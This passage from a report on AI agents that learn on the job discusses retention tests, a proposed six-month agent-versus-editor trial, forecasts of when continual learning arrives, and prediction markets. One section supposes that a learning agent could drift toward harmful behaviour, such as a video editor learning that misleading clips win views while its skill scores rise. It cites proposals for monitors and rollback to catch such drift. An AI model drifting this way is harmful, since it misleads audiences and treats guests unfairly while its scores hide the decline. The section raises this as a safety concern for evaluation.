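where F is the pass rate of the agent under test, N is the rate of the copy that never received the correction and R is the rate of the copy with the reminder. Zhou and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the scale. If the condition with all the rules in context stands in for R, Mem0's retention was (42.5 − 31.6) / (55.0 − 31.6), or 47%, before any time had passed. If R is hardly higher than N, the correction makes no difference to the model and can't be used to measure retention.

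Pass^3, the share of checks an agent passes on all three days, shows whether it fails the same corrections each day, which the daily rates can't show. If an agent passes 80% of the checks each day and always fails the same ones, pass^3 is 80%, and a manager can find out which corrections need repeating. If its failures are random, pass^3 is about 51%, and the manager can't rely on it to follow any of the corrections. A daily rate that falls from 80% to 50% would instead suggest that the agent is forgetting corrections.

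To test withdrawal, the person takes back a random third of the lasting corrections after the check on day 7. On day 28, the agent should still follow the remaining corrections but not the withdrawn ones. Testers should save the notes, the retrieved text and the agent's actions at every check, so that they can tell whether the agent failed to write a note correctly, find it or follow it.

With 100 corrections, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the margins for retention and for the withdrawn third are wider. A sample this size is enough to detect an agent that loses half of what people tell it, but not one that loses a twentieth. Testers could first run the 200 tasks in a day or two, which would cost little and expose most problems with notes. They would still need the full four weeks with real users to learn whether people keep correcting the agent, and they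 should repeat the day-28 check whenever the developer replaces the model. A full trial against human staff could use the same schedule for new employees, but a person can't be copied, so each correction could be tested after only one of the three delays.

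## Comparing an agent with a new employee over several months

Patel's test of an AI video editor after six months already describes the result that a full trial against human staff would look for. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would understand his preferences, the channel and what works for the audience. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Patel framed the test as a comparison, asking when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him for six months.

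These two versions can have different answers. An employer might have no preference because the AI is cheaper, or because it was excellent on its first day, even if it has learned nothing since. The first version is closer to the continual learning objection because it concerns what the editor has come to understand. So a trial has to measure how good the work is after six months and, separately, how much of that quality came from experience.

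### What people gain from months in a job

Some of the best data on human learning come from technical support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers for a company that sells business software, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. New workers without the assistant resolved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and about 2.5 after eight to ten months, an increase of 39%. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months.

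These figures may overstate how much individuals learned. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, and if the weaker ones leave sooner, the average rises without anyone improving. But when the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only one month were hardly faster. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are noisy, but they suggest that people had learned something lasting.

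This doesn't quite fit Patel's saxophone analogy. The assistant's training gave extra weight to chats by top performers, so newcomers picked up some of those workers' skill from its written suggestions. Unlike the pupils in the analogy, they could also try each suggestion on a real customer and see the result. Trying the suggestions seems to have mattered, because workers who mostly ignored them were no faster during breakdowns.

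METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a much larger gap between insiders and outsiders in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed the people who maintained one of its own code repositories and outside contractors on real issues from that repository. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

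Only four issues had times for both groups, and on one of them the contractor's solution wasn't good enough to use. The gap also can't all be due to knowledge of this codebase, because the contractors often didn't know the general tools and techniques it relied on. The AI models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. A maintainer added simple comments to ten files in five minutes, but no model completed that job in about 30 attempts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the result is weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

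### Human baselines for the benchmarks

Few agent benchmarks include people. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. The tested agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. The participants could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, so the agent was compared with people who had AI help. Asawa and colleagues haven't yet published human scores for Continual Learning Bench, and Epoch AI's paid EBR-bench players each spent less than two working weeks on it. None of these projects follows a new employee through the first months of a job.

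### A six-month trial

Nobody appears to have run the trial that Patel's criterion requires. The design below is a proposal, although several parts come from published work.

Fifteen video channels each hire an editor and start an agent on the same day. Both get the channel's archive of past episodes, earlier edits and audience figures. For six months, both edit every episode without seeing each other's work, and the owner comments on both edits. The comments will differ because the mistakes do, but the owner should spend the same time on each and give reasons to both. The trial would be very unfair if the owner explained things to the human but only sent the agent a finished cut, because reasons could greatly affect how much the agent learns. In one part of *AhaBench* (2026), a person teaches a model a computation, which the model then has to apply to new inputs. The same model solved 94.0%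 of these problems when the teaching included an explanation and code, and 6.0% when it consisted only of a question and its answer.

The new employee can use ordinary AI tools, as most employers would now expect, but not the agent being tested. Access to these tools makes the employee harder for the agent to match, because the support workers with an AI assistant improved much faster than those without one.

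At the end, everyone does the same nine new tasks for their channel, such as cutting a segment or choosing clips to post. A reset copy of the agent, which has the original archive but none of the experience, does them too. This is the stateless control from Continual Learning Bench. Nobody can reset a person, so each channel also brings in a newcomer that week as a rough substitute. Other copies of the agent help separate different explanations.

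| Comparison after six months | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Experienced agent and the hire | Patel's criterion |
| Experienced agent and its reset copy | What the agent learned on the job |
| The hire and a newcomer | Roughly what a person learned on the job |
| Experienced agent and a reset copy that has just read all the owner's comments | Whether doing the work adds anything to reading about it |
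| Experienced agent and the newest model, with no experience | Whether waiting for a better model beats learning |
| The newest model with and without the agent's notes | Whether the lessons survive an upgrade |

Three people who know the channel, including the owner, mark the work without knowing who did it. METR found that maintainers agreed with each other far more than contractors did when scoring solutions (correlations of 88–91%, against 50–60%), so outside graders would probably add noise. METR's marking scale also suits video with little change: 1 for work the owner could publish as it is, 0.75 for work with small flaws that needn't delay publication, 0.25 for work that needs changes before publication, and 0 for a cut that someone has to redo.

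Blinding will be difficult, because an owner who has commented on an editor's work for six months may recognise it. The graders should therefore guess who made each edit. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the owner's marks should count for less.

The same graders should also mark work from the first and last months together, in random order. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent for which changes in who reviewed its work hid its improvement. If a strict grader joined halfway through, an editor's scores could stay flat even though the editor had improved.

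Marks from the owner and colleagues measure how well the agent and the new employee have learned the team's preferences better than they measure how well the two understand the audience. To test that understanding, each could be shown two clips before the channel posts them and predict which will get more views. A program can score the predictions, so the scores don't depend on anyone's taste.

The job, the six-month period and the human standard come from Patel. The reset copy, the marking scale and the warning about changing graders come from the studies named above. Like this comparison, *AhaBench* keeps a later test fixed while varying the experience before it. The rest of the design is new to this report, including the fifteen channels, the matched comments, the newcomers, the guessing check and the clip predictions. The checks of retained corrections at 1, 7 and 28 days could run during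 the same comparison.

### Keeping the model fixed

The agent has to use the same model version throughout the trial, because any improvement from switching to a newer model would look like learning. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported a score of 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Four months earlier, Sonnet 4 had led with 42.2%. An agent that switched from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during the trial could have improved by 19 points on OSWorld without remembering anything about its employer.

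In Project Vend, a long-running experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop. The shop did better in its second phase, but by then the company had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added new tools and AI colleagues. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, so it is hard to tell whether Claude learned from its own experience.

Asking the developer for a fixed version may not be enough, because the performance of the agent in *Reliability of AI Agents* also changed when no release was recorded. A reset copy of the agent being tested should therefore repeat a set of standard tasks every month. If its score changes, something other than experience is responsible.

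A fixed model will be out of date when the results arrive, which is a serious drawback. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where trials often assume that an AI system stays the same. It cites a proposal to allow updates during a trial, under the trial's own supervision. That could work here if the agent and the reset copy get each update on the same day. The difference between their scores would still show the value of experience at each date, but the agent's scores over time would no longer form a clean learning curve.

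### How many tasks the trial needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to compare two models that answer the same questions. It works equally well for an agent and a person. In simplified form,

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on a task, and δ is the smallest average difference that the trial should be able to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the testers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size δ, which statisticians call 80% power. Suppose that s is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

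n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.1² = 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.01 ≈ 70.6

so the trial needs 71 paired tasks. The 0.3 is only an assumption, and a small pilot should check it. If s were 0.4, the answer would be 126.

Failing to find a difference wouldn't show that the agent was as good as the hire. To show that, the testers should decide beforehand to tolerate a shortfall of at most 0.1, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (agent minus hire) to lie above −0.1. If the two are equally good, 71 tasks also give an 80% chance of passing this test.

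The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but they aren't if the same hire does nine of them for the same owner. Miller found that ignoring such dependence in one real benchmark understated the standard error by a factor of three. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per channel and ρ is the share of the variance in the paired differences that comes from differences between channels. If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8, and the trial needs 71 × 1.8, or about 128 tasks. Fifteen channels with nine tasks each provide 135.

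Patel could run a smaller version on his own channel with 71 tasks. He would learn whether the agent did better than the one editor he hired. That might be all he wants to know, but other employers wouldn't learn much from it, because that editor might be unusually good or bad. He would also need short tasks, since a weekly show produces only 26 episodes in six months.

Comparing how much the agent and the hire learned is harder than comparing their final work, because it involves four scores per task instead of two. If the two gains vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance doubles and the trial needs 142 tasks before any correction for channels. With 135 tasks and the correction, the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.14 between the two gains. Repeating each task helps a little, but only the agent can do that. In one of Miller's examples, with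 198 questions, running both models ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. If only one model is run ten times, the same formula gives 10.8 points.

### Does the agent need to learn at all?

Amodei told Patel that AI may be taking a different path. He expects a sufficiently capable model to look through all of Patel's past interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions online, question the staff, and then use what it learned to do the job. He thinks models already get to know a codebase by reading it, which people think of as taking six months, and he said unfamiliarity with the code wasn't among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells Claude Code, but he also conceded that learning in context is somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning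 on the job.

An agent that starts far enough ahead of a new employee may not need to learn. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 every month, while a hire starts at 0.50 and gains 0.05 a month. The hire catches up after four months and reaches 0.80 after six. But the hire's average over those six months is only 0.65, and it takes eight months to raise that average to the agent's 0.70. In a job with turnover as high as a contact centre's, many hires would leave around then or soon afterwards, and their replacements would start at 0.50.

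Upgrading to a new model can partly substitute for learning on the job. Patel's rating of five out of ten in June 2025 had risen to perhaps seven by February 2026, at least for choosing clips. Both ratings were offhand and the first covered several tasks, but if the improvement is real, the most likely reason is that the models had improved in general. An employer who gets that much improvement from an upgrade every eight months may not care much that the agent learned nothing in between.

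Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. No training set includes what a particular owner finds funny or which guest insists on approving every clip, so a new model has no more of this information than the old one did.

This reply is convincing about knowledge that nobody has written down. It is less convincing about private records, because a model can read them on its first day, and Amodei's example of the codebase shows how much they can cover. ReScopeBench tested agents on the unwritten rules of simulated workplaces, and its results support Patel. GPT-6 Astra scored only 5.3 points more than GPT-5.5 without experience, but 11.3 points more with it. Even allowing for the test's limits on looking things up, the newer model seems to have been mainly better at learning the workplace, and it still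 had to learn it.

Upgrades probably can't replace learning in jobs that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, and nobody knows how many jobs do. METR's maintainers suggest that insiders can have a very large advantage even in programming, but some of that advantage was general skill that a modern agent already has.

Frequent upgrades also affect where an agent should keep its lessons. A new model can read the old one's notes, but an adapter trained for one model generally won't work with its successor. Even if Patel is right that lessons work better when stored in the weights, an employer who changes models every few months might reasonably prefer written notes.

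### Testing again after the trial

If the agent passes, its employer has evidence about that agent on that day, but an agent that really does learn will be different by month nine. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual practice of testing a model before release and assuming that the results hold for every user from then on. Once systems learn from experience, two copies that were identical at release can behave differently after six months with different employers. The paper's definition of continual learning excludes new releases, which is another reason for the trial to treat upgrades separately.

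Some of the changes may be harmful. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. A video editor that learns from view counts might discover that misleading clips get many views. Its skill scores could keep rising while its judgement about what is fair to a guest got worse, so the tests need to cover how the agent tends to behave as well as what it can do.

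Testing the system after every change would be ideal, but the authors consider this infeasible for an agent that changes constantly and differently for each user. They propose running systems through long simulated histories before release and pausing the learning at regular intervals to test them. The results would also be used to train monitors that forecast how a deployed copy is likely to change. They cite an earlier proposal for medical devices, which combined monitoring after approval with standard tests while the system learns.

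This position paper reports no experiment showing that such forecasts work, and the authors explain why the forecasts might fail. Small differences in experience could grow into large differences in behaviour, as small errors do in a weather forecast, and a simulation might miss the rare history that leads to a bad result. The authors suggest that developers build systems whose learning stops or rolls back when the monitors can no longer track it.

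A single employer could run a modest version of the trial now. Once a month, the employer could copy the agent, switch off the copy's learning, and give it the same kinds of tasks as in the trial, plus a few where the popular choice is wrong. If the score falls, the employer can restore the agent's notes from the previous month, which is not possible with a human editor.

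## Forecasts of when agents will learn on the job

Nobody has run the six-month trial, but several people have predicted when an agent would pass it or do something that sounds similar. Their dates range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Much of that spread comes from people predicting different things.

### Patel's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028

Patel's video editor was an example of a broader claim. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to pick up any kind of office work "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". This forecast is demanding because it covers any kind of office work. It would be wrong if an AI editor passed the trial but an agent in a biology lab failed it.

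He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, so he didn't expect it within a few years. But seven years is a long time in AI. Seven years before he wrote, OpenAI had just released GPT-1, the first model in the series that led to ChatGPT. He also said his probability distributions were very wide. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over seven years would mean about 9% a year, and 29% by the end of 2028.

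Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put that last number at 50%. In a comment on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he called this his only serious disagreement with Patel. He expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by about early 2028, which would speed up research on algorithms, and then to take over the rest of AI research. Discoveries that feel like they belong in 2032 would instead arrive later in 2028. He did not argue that learning on the job is easier than Patel thinks.

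A reader's comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the same argument with numbers. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, then after a few years 5 to 15 years of work would remain. Automated research might do that work in 1 to 3 years, which would require research to go about five times as fast.

Greenblatt also expects automated AI research to come first, before AI matches the best human learners on the job. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much as a person does from each calculation, that amount of computing would immediately make it vastly superhuman. So matching people at learning is a very high bar, and agents may do a lot of valuable work before they reach it. (Greenblatt's own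 median for when things go "crazy" was also roughly 2032.)

The main question was whether AI that can't learn like a person could discover how to build AI that can. Patel found this very implausible in December 2025 but had largely accepted it by November 2026. That should make his forecast earlier than 2032, but he doesn't seem to have published a new date. The closest thing is a scenario for the end of 2027, which he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 without giving it a probability. In it, an agent works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training adds what the agent learned to the model's weights.

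### The milestone behind Kokotajlo's date

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on when AI takes over programming, and his date for that has moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had shortened slightly again.

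The August update includes a simple model that shows where such a date comes from. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u was 2 in August 2026, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a u of about 20. Then

time remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which points to May 2028. The answer is sensitive to the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. With a u of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same formula gives 44 months, or spring 2030.

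Halstead gives only a 60% chance that the automated coder arrives by January 2030. All three authors now assume in their forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown wouldn't make the forecasts wrong. The update gives no separate date for learning on the job. If learning on the job still follows the automated coder within months, Kokotajlo's date of the end of 2028 remains about right, but the model doesn't cover that step.

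### Predictions for 2026

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" the following year. Transformer omits the "probably" when quoting him, which makes the prediction sound firmer. In the quoted remark, Douglas gives no reasons and doesn't say whom the solution would have to satisfy.

gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) says that unidentified researchers at Google DeepMind also predicted 2026. The excitement came partly from Google's Nested Learning, a model design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Transformer reports that an investor asked its lead author, Ali Behrouz, how far the design went towards continual learning. Behrouz replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

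Amodei said in mid-2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". He didn't say when it would be solved, so this is more an opinion about difficulty than a forecast.

In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted more specifically that skills (the instruction files described earlier) and context would solve most of the problem, that this would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. He reasoned that developers release a better model every few months, so a company that trained its own lessons into the weights would have to repeat the work each time or stay one model behind.

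How soon this could work depends on the job. An agent that read and wrote 30,000 tokens each working day would accumulate about 3.9 million in six months, only four times the million-token windows that some agents already have. But Patel notes in his June 2026 essay that an hour of video takes up around a million tokens. An agent that watched raw footage could fill its window in about an hour, so video editing may be one of the last office jobs for which context is enough.

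### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the longest of these forecasts in an October 2025 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that agents lacked continual learning, were not intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input and couldn't use computers properly. He expected it to take about a decade "to work through all of those issues".

A longer extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows that Karpathy was talking about when Patel would prefer an agent to one of his employees. His decade is therefore an estimate of when agents will have overcome the last weakness that prevents this. If agents learned on the job by 2029 but another weakness lasted until 2035, Karpathy would still be right. Transformer also reports him saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning, which could take much less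 than a decade.

In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), Patel asked Karpathy why he had chosen ten years instead of one or fifty. Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. He said the problems seemed tractable but difficult, and that averaging it out "just feels like a decade". Patel, who had given his own median of 2032 four months earlier, told Karpathy he had no idea whether continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years.

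### Daily updates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives the earliest date for regular weight updates. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model in January 2027, Agent-2, that never finishes training, because the company updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version produced.

This is quite different from learning a job. Agent-2 practises on video games, coding problems and research tasks, and OpenBrain doesn't release it to the public, so the January prediction could come true without any employer seeing an agent improve. The scenario comes closer to addressing the continual learning objection in March 2027, when the next model gets a long-term memory made of numbers instead of text. All the agents at one company can share parts of this memory.

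The authors called the pace of events in 2027 roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo added in his comments on Patel's essay that their actual medians were somewhat later than the scenario. The August 2026 update estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At that speed, the 21 months between April 2025 and January 2027 would stretch to put the daily updates between March and October 2027. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate of the pace comes from other measures, such as how much AI speeds up research.

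### Different dates or different predictions?

The table compares the forecasts. Patel said what he would count as success, but most of the other forecasters didn't, so most of the last column is inferred from their wording.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | When | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A leading company updates its best model's weights every day | January 2027 | Evidence from inside the company |
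| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any office job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 | Agents match new hires after six months in a wide range of jobs |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same as Patel's | 50% by the end of 2028 | The same result |
| Amodei, mid-2025 | Continual learning is easier than it seems | No date | Rapid progress without a major new idea |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents overcome this and several other weaknesses | About 2035 | Employers prefer an agent to an employee |
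| Douglas, December 2025 | Continual learning is solved "in a satisfying way" | Probably 2026 | Users rarely have to repeat a correction |
| Patel, December 2025 | Laboratories release something that they call continual learning | Probably 2026 | A product sold under that description |
| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | 5 to 10 years after that | The same as for his June forecast |
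| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context are good enough | Clear within the year | An agent with fixed weights keeps up with a new hire in ordinary office work |

Patel and Kokotajlo have the same achievement in mind but disagree about when it will happen, because they expected automated research to speed things up by different amounts. Mowshowitz and Patel mostly disagree about what is needed. If by early 2027 an agent never forgot a manager's instructions about the sales report but still couldn't tell which clips an audience would find funny, Mowshowitz could fairly say that he was right, even though Patel's milestone would still be a long way off.

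Nearly all of these forecasts could come true. Notes might become good enough for most office work in early 2027, a laboratory might start daily updates later that year, agents might learn like people by 2028, and employers might still prefer people for some jobs until 2035.

Patel expects progress to be gradual. In his December essay, he compares continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He doesn't expect anyone to announce one day that the problem is solved, so even people who agree on the definition may disagree for years about whether agents meet it.

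His August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that outsiders could watch for customers becoming reluctant to switch from one company's agent to another's. At present, a programmer can start a project with one agent and finish it with another. If agents learned on the job, switching would be like firing someone with months of experience. Such reluctance would be useful evidence, although incompatible file formats or long contracts could also keep customers from leaving.

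### A small survey of researchers

In 2026, the AI safety researchers whose broad definition of continual learning was given earlier also surveyed some of their colleagues. They asked how likely continually learning agents were to be widespread within three years. Five of the seven respondents put the probability below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

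Seven answers are very weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. Even if the seven had been a random sample, the true share of researchers who would answer below 50% could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The sample wasn't random, and several respondents were students or research fellows. The organisers describe the survey as fairly low-effort and say a better one would include more established experts.

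Some of the 70-point range probably reflects different readings of the question. In the comments, one person who answered 40% said they would have answered 65% if the question had been about working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Two commenters read the definition as requiring changes to the weights, which would exclude an agent that writes its own skill files. Another thought the definition wasn't rigorous enough to forecast at all. The organisers have since reworded the definition, which now explicitly allows for notes.

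### How the forecasts for 2026 stand in December

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong by any standard Patel would accept. The best models learn a simulated workplace well from their own notes, but Huang and colleagues found them slow to correct those notes after the workplace changed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents often went against preferences that users had already taught them. Douglas could point to programmers who may well be satisfied with an agent that remembers old projects, but few people would call the problem solved.

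Mowshowitz's forecast has been more accurate. As he predicted, nearly all of the improvement measured in workplace tests came from notes and context. Whether notes are "plenty good enough" is still in dispute, and nobody has compared an agent that relies on notes with a new hire over several months. He also predicted that the answer would be clear, which it isn't yet. If "within the year" means twelve months from when he wrote, the forecast period ends in February 2027.

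Patel's prediction that laboratories would release something called continual learning is hard to score because it depends on what they call their features. Agents have gained more memory features, but in August he was still writing about continual learning as something to come. He also mentioned an upcoming "dreaming" feature in leaked source code for Claude Code, and guessed that it would only write more text files. Such a feature might fulfil the prediction if Anthropic called it continual learning, though Patel also said that whatever the laboratories released would be real progress.

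*AI 2027*'s date for daily updates is a month away. Its authors' estimate of the pace implies that the date will probably pass without daily updates. If a company were already doing such updates internally, outsiders might not know.

The lack of human-level learning so far is very weak evidence for Patel's forecast over Kokotajlo's. If the chance of achieving it were constant each year, Patel's forecast would have implied about an 86% chance that it would not arrive by December 2026, and Kokotajlo's about 74%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour Patel's by only 54% to 46%. Even that overstates the evidence, because Kokotajlo expected most of the progress to come in 2028.

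### Does a record of slow forecasts settle it?

Recent AI forecasts have usually been too late, so all of these dates may be too. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's mid-January predictions for the year, about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, already looked too conservative by early March.

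This is a reason to take the earlier dates more seriously, but it is weak evidence about learning on the job. Forecasts about mathematics scores concern skills that developers can train before release, using problems with answers that a program can check. Patel's objection is about what an agent learns after release, from a few remarks by one employer. Progress could be very fast on the first and slow on the second. Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predicted.

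Todd's revenue figures count against the second half of that remark. Expert forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers evidently find these models very useful. But they might be paying for agents that are excellent from the start and no better after a hundred days, so the revenue doesn't show that agents have learned to improve at a job.

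Todd also found that company leaders were an exception, because their forecasts had been slightly too optimistic. Amodei runs Anthropic and Douglas works there, so this finding is no reason to shift their forecasts earlier.

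## Prediction markets and public bets

Unlike most of these forecasters, anyone who opens a prediction market or makes a bet has to say exactly what would decide it, because somebody must eventually pay out. These written conditions are called the resolution criteria. People have traded on at least three questions about continual learning on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and the criteria for each require something different.

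### How trades become a probability

Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which users can't exchange for cash. On a yes-or-no question, a YES share pays 1 mana if the answer turns out to be yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.57 mana implies a 57% chance of yes. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to make 0.13 mana on each share bought at that price, and buying shares pushes the price up.

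The seller is often a program, which holds a pool of both kinds of share. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives the rule it follows. In the simplest case, a question that opens at 50%, the program keeps y × n constant, where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, and

price of YES = n / (y + n)

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, and a newcomer bets all 1,000 of their free mana on YES. The program uses the mana to create 1,000 new shares of each kind, then gives the newcomer YES shares until y × n is back to one million. That leaves 2,000 NO shares and 500 YES shares, so the price, which is the market's probability, rises from 50% to 2,000 / 2,500, or 80%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would raise it to about 55%.

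A price from a small pool with few traders deserves little weight. Heavy trading in the past doesn't make it much more reliable. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that earlier traders' shares are locked in and a new trade needs someone willing to take the other side now. Manifold publishes a record of how well prices across the site have matched outcomes, but this site-wide record is weak evidence about a question with a dozen traders. The person who writes a question also decides the answer, and moderators overrule that decision only in exceptional cases.

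### Weight updates in a leading model before 2028

The most carefully specified of the three is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* It stood at 57% in May 2026, with apparently 12 traders. For a YES, all of the following must happen before January 1, 2028:

1. A model ranks in the top ten on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers, while some public version of that model has the learning feature.
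2. Ordinary users can get the feature, so a research demonstration isn't enough.
3. The new information goes into the model's parameters. Putting it in the context doesn't count.
4. The updates happen automatically, during or after a user's sessions. Training that somebody starts by hand, or that runs only once a week, doesn't count.
5. The updates build on one another. Training a fresh adapter in each session and throwing away the last one doesn't count.

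The third condition excludes notes, retrieval and long context, which produced nearly all of the improvement in the workplace tests. It also excludes the memory features that people already use. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

A model could meet all five conditions without getting better at anything, for example by storing a user's birthday in its weights.

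The last two conditions date from January 2026. The question's author, Samuel Knoche, had noticed that Google let customers train a low-rank adapter on its Gemini 2.5 models, didn't think this should count, and asked the traders what should. The new conditions tightened the rules, but Knoche also loosened them by making clear that the version on LMArena need not be the version that learns. In December 2025, before these changes, Manifold had the question at 36%, with apparently three traders. So the rise to 57% might reflect news about research, the clearer rules, or just the opinions of the nine people who joined. At one point a single trader offered to bet 10,000 mana on NO at 50%, compared with total trading on the question of about 18,000 mana by May.

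Oddly, Knoche could reasonably rule that Patel's scenario for the end of 2027 fails the fourth condition, because a person sets off the weekly update with a thumbs up after a week's work. Engram, the company that Biderman and Lin co-founded, trains models on each customer's information, and its research combines knowledge in the weights with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Engram could succeed completely without affecting the market if the underlying model isn't in LMArena's top ten, or if the training happens before the agent starts work and not after its sessions.

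There are also versions with 2027 and 2029 deadlines. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* stood at 25% in March 2026, with apparently three traders and about 500 mana traded. Its title implies a deadline at the end of 2026, but its criteria still read "before January 1, 2028", presumably because the author copied them from the other question. Traders could therefore be betting on deadlines a year apart.

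The main question is still a reasonable test of whether developers will find it worth updating weights from individual users' sessions, which is one part of the argument. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a reason to expect that they will, arguing that recent research has brought such methods closer than most people assume. If no such product exists by 2028 but agents keep up with new hires anyway, Lambert will have been right that updating the weights didn't matter.

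### A conceptual breakthrough before 2027

Manifold's question *Will there by [sic] a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* rose from 37% in September 2025 to 40% in October, with only about 190 mana traded in between.

This question also concerns "continual learning", but its criteria are almost the opposite of Knoche's. The breakthrough has to make models better at learning from context, so a model that kept its accuracy over very long documents could qualify even if it forgot everything when the session closed. The advance must also be major and conceptual, apply to general language models, win wide acceptance, and be in models that the public can use. A paper with a very good result isn't enough. The question's example of such a paper is Titans, a design with a memory that adapts while the model runs, which Knoche's question lists as a kind of learning that counts.

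The criteria exclude models that get better at learning in context "through more scaling", which is a large part of what Lambert and Mowshowitz expect. If the newest models' large gains on ReScopeBench came from training larger models on more practice environments, those gains don't count, even if employers would value them. Outsiders usually can't tell why a model improved, because the leading companies publish little about how they build their models. Whoever resolves this question may have to judge the cause with no public evidence beyond the improvement itself.

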